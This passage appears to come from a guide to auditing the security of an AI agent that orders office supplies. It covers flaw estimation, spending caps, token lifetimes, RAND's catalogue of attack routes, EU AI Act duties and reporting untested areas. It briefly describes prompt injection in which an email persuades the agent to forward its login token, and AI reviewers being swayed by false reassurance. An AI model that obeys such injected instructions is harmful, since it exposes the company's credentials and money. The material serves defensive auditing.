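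The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose an AI finds nine flaws, a person finds six, and four appear on both lists. The AI found four of the person's six, or two-thirds, so its nine flaws are perhaps two-thirds of the total, which would then be about 13.5. The two lists contain 11 different flaws, so two or three probably remain. This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both overlook the same kinds of flaw, the true total is higher.

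### Weighting by harm

A count treats a bug that garbles a date and one that empties a bank account as equal. To compare plans properly, the company should multiply each class by the average harm of a weakness in it, hᵢ:

expected harm left = Σ hᵢnᵢ(1 − sᵢdᵢ)

The weights can change which plan is better. In the invented example, the better code review removes 0.54 of a code weakness and the network test removes one network weakness. The code review therefore prevents more harm if an average code weakness is more than about 1.85 times (1 divided by 0.54) as harmful as an average network weakness. If a code weakness would cost $100,000 and a network weakness $20,000, the code review saves $54,000 and the network test $20,000. The company should compare these savings with the price of each test.

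The harm estimate should include the chance that an attacker will find and use the weakness, which depends on who the likely attackers are. It should also score a chain of weaknesses as a whole, because a company that scored the three settings behind the token-store attack separately would underestimate the loss.

### When two methods miss the same flaws

If two methods detect shares d₁ and d₂ of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they detect:

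1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

If two reviews each caught 90 per cent of problems and their misses were independent, together they would catch 99 per cent, and a second review would look like a cheap way to reach that figure.

Suppose instead that 8 per cent of the flaws are of a kind that neither review can recognise. Each review misses those and another 2 per cent by chance. The chance misses rarely coincide, so both reviews miss about 8.04 per cent of the flaws. In the invented example, that leaves an average of 0.48 code weaknesses undetected instead of 0.06. Ten more reviews of the same kind would still leave 0.48, because they couldn't recognise those flaws either.

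Switching to another vendor's model may not solve this, since false reassurance swayed models from several vendors. A method that relies on a different kind of evidence is more likely to help. It could be a proof, a test on the running system or a review by someone who knows how the company works. To check for shared blind spots, the company can plant weaknesses and count how many both methods miss.

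### Limiting the damage from undetected flaws

Some measures reduce harm even if nobody finds the weakness. Suppose each of the 4.6 weaknesses left after the code-only review would allow $50,000 in false payments, and a spending limit reduces that to $10,000. The expected harm then falls from $230,000 to $46,000, the same reduction as finding 80 per cent of the remaining weaknesses.

An attacker could split a large purchase into small orders, so the company could cap total spending without approval at $2,000 a day. That would limit the loss to $10,000 if an accountant checks the orders every five working days. On busy days, once spending reaches the cap, genuine orders would have to wait for an employee to approve them, and frequent requests can lead people to approve without looking. The gate has to enforce the cap. Ajayi warns clients not to accept instructions to the model as a substitute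 for access control.

A token that expires after five minutes would stop the 2026 attack on Cloudflare's service, which needs about 11 minutes, but not necessarily Interrupt Injection, which is much faster once prepared. An attacker who keeps their access can also steal the next token. The agent has to renew each five-minute token 288 times a day, instead of 24 with hourly tokens, and it stops working within minutes if the service that issues them fails. It also needs a lasting credential to request new tokens, and an attacker could steal that instead.

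A dedicated machine prevents other customers' programs from timing the agent's cache or flipping bits in its memory, because they never run on the same server. The company doesn't need to know whether the hardware is vulnerable to either attack. But it has to pay for the whole server even if the agent uses only an eighth of it, and for a spare machine if the agent must keep running through a breakdown. A dedicated machine doesn't protect against the provider's own staff or a program that an attacker has already got onto the server.

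**Confirmation through a second channel.** The company can extend its callback rule to suppliers by having an employee call a number from earlier records before any change of bank account takes effect. At ten minutes per call, confirming six account changes a month would take an hour. Confirming all 200 monthly purchases would take more than 33 hours, so the company should reserve the calls for changes that redirect money. The check fails if the attacker has also altered the stored number.

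Limiting the agent's permissions also helps. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission. If the office agent doesn't need to delete email, the company can remove that permission so that a prompt injection can't make the agent delete any. Employees then have to do any occasional deleting themselves.

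All of these measures can have flaws themselves. A spending cap offers no protection if an attacker can edit it, so the gate that enforces it deserves the most careful review and, where possible, a proof of correctness. None of these measures can recover a confidential email once the agent has sent it to the wrong person.

### RAND's catalogue of attack routes

The company can compare its plan with a list made for a similar purpose. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, catalogued 38 routes for stealing the weights of an advanced AI model. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and looked for real attacks that had used each route. They included a few routes without public evidence if several experts knew of real cases, or if most of those who commented considered the route new but likely.

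The office agent uses another company's model, so it has no weights to steal, but attackers can steal its login tokens in many of the same ways.

| RAND's category | Number of routes | Examples | Where the plan covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks a patch | Code and live network |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, cracked passwords | Staff and live network |
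| Undermining access control | 4 | A flaw or back door in the login system | Code, but only if the login system is in scope |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of data | Live network |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes a system run code | Prompt injection, in part |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels, wiretaps | Processor timing, in part |
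| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | A planted device, an armed break-in | Physical access, in part |
| Supply chain | 3 | A vendor that holds the company's information | Mostly missing |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, a planted job candidate | Mostly missing |

The plan has gaps in the last two rows. It tests whether an attacker can deceive employees, but an employee who has taken a bribe isn't being deceived. Training and callback rules don't prevent bribery, though requiring two people to approve a payment at least forces the attacker to corrupt both. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. For the supply chain, the company should list everyone who handles the agent's data, starting with the provider of its model, and find out what each could do with it.

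The catalogue also has gaps when applied to the office agent. RAND left out prompt injection that does not lead to running code, because it is less likely to help anyone steal weights. But an email can persuade the agent to forward its token without running any code. The catalogue also omits split orders, since they are not theft. The attacks a list includes depend on what it is meant to protect. RAND's follow-up covers algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models, and identifies 44 attack routes.

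RAND also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for five levels of attacker, from least to most capable. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the two highest. An ordinary company can leave defense against most of those to its provider and its government. But a route that sounds exotic may be cheap. RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a device remotely.

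The scores describe a single operation, so an attacker who tries many times has a better chance of success. Opinions on side channels varied widely, which makes an average score less informative. The scores also date from 2024, before AI models became good at finding unknown flaws, so a company using them today should probably raise those for weaker attackers.

RAND's main conclusion is that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. The invented example illustrates this, because better code review does not reduce the four weaknesses outside the code.

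### What the EU AI Act requires

The legal duties depend on what the agent does and on who built it. The European Commission confirms that the AI Act's rules for AI systems also cover agents. The office agent writes to suppliers, so the Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, probably apply to it. The company also has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty, companies had to ensure that understanding.

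The Act's main security duties apply to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this status depends on a system's intended use, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. An agent that orders office supplies probably isn't high-risk. If the company also used the agent to rank job applicants, it would probably become high-risk, even if an employee approved its rankings. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exclude a system from the category.

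The duties start on 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products like lifts and vehicles. The European Union delayed them partly because the technical standards were late.

The provider of a high-risk system must make it resilient to outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires security appropriate to the risks throughout the system's life, but it does not prescribe a network or hardware test. A company that built its own agent could be both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

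The duties that the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out for deployers are more practical. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor how the system runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A serious audit finding could therefore oblige the company to switch the agent off.

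These duties affect what evidence the company should keep. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisation chart does not demonstrate oversight. The company needs to name the reviewer, define what they may decide and what makes them intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short, because if the company tests its network once a year, a tester could discover a break-in that is older than the logs.

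Companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, like the one the office agent uses, have separate duties. Article 55 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*) requires them to test their models against attack. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that they should protect the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

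The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) matches methods to weaknesses much as the office agent's plan does:

- Automated review is acceptable for the software interfaces that can reach an unreleased model's weights.
- Red teams test network and physical access.
- Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, cover the systems that face the public.
- Integrity tests check staff who might misuse their access.
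- Outside experts review the security where the developer's own expertise is inadequate.

Many of these items include the words "as appropriate", so two developers could both follow the code and test very different amounts. The code also cites RAND's report as an example of guidance that developers can compare their security against.

Developers that sign must tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for a model's safety. They must update the case when the model gains new tools or abilities, when its use changes, or after a serious incident or near miss. For their most capable models, they normally update it at least every six months. The company could do the same by writing down, for each row of its plan, what would invalidate the last result.

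A developer's compliance protects the developer's model, but it does not show whether the office agent's token store has a password. Outside the high-risk category, the AI Act lets the company decide most of the plan, though data protection law and, for financial firms, DORA add further duties. An audit cannot settle whether the company complies with these laws, and Ajayi tells testers not to present a technical test as proof of compliance.

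### Reporting what nobody tested

Readers of an audit report can easily assume that an area it doesn't mention was tested and had no problems. The report should therefore list the untested areas beside the findings and give the reason each was not tested, because the remedy depends on the reason. Here is an invented list for the office agent.

| Area | What the testers did | What they did not test, and why | What would close the gap |
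|---|---|---|---|
| Processor timing | Ran four known attacks on a matching machine | The shared server, because the provider refused permission | The provider's own results, or a dedicated machine |
| Physical access | Read the provider's certificate | The building and the chips, because the contract excluded them | A site inspection |
| Live network | Scanned from outside and attacked a copy | Attacks from inside the live network, because no one was free to watch | A supervised test at a weekend |
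| Staff | Sent 300 simulated phishing emails | Telephone calls, because the company did not approve them | Approval from the company and its staff representatives |
| Unstated rules | Reviewed the approval code | Whether split orders need approval, because nobody had decided | A decision by the finance director |

Where the testers found nothing, the report should describe how thoroughly they searched. If none of 300 hostile emails fooled the agent, the true success rate of such emails could still be as high as about 1 per cent. CSET points out that failing to exploit a flaw does not prove that a system is secure.

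Ajayi also asks testers to separate the harm they demonstrated from the harm they think could follow, and both from assumptions they did not test. For example, testers may have shown that a contractor's account can reach the monitoring machine and inferred that it could also reach the token store. If they stopped there, the report should not say the tokens were stolen. When testers reject a possible finding, they should record why and under what conditions someone should try again.

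Someone with the authority to accept each remaining risk should sign for it and set a date to review it. Otherwise, the company may list the same area as untested in its report year after year.

A full list of untested areas would also help an attacker, so the company has a good reason to restrict access to it. The company can give customers a shorter list of the classes of weakness the audit left out, without the addresses, versions or reasons. A customer who reads that the audit covered only source code will at least know to ask about the network.
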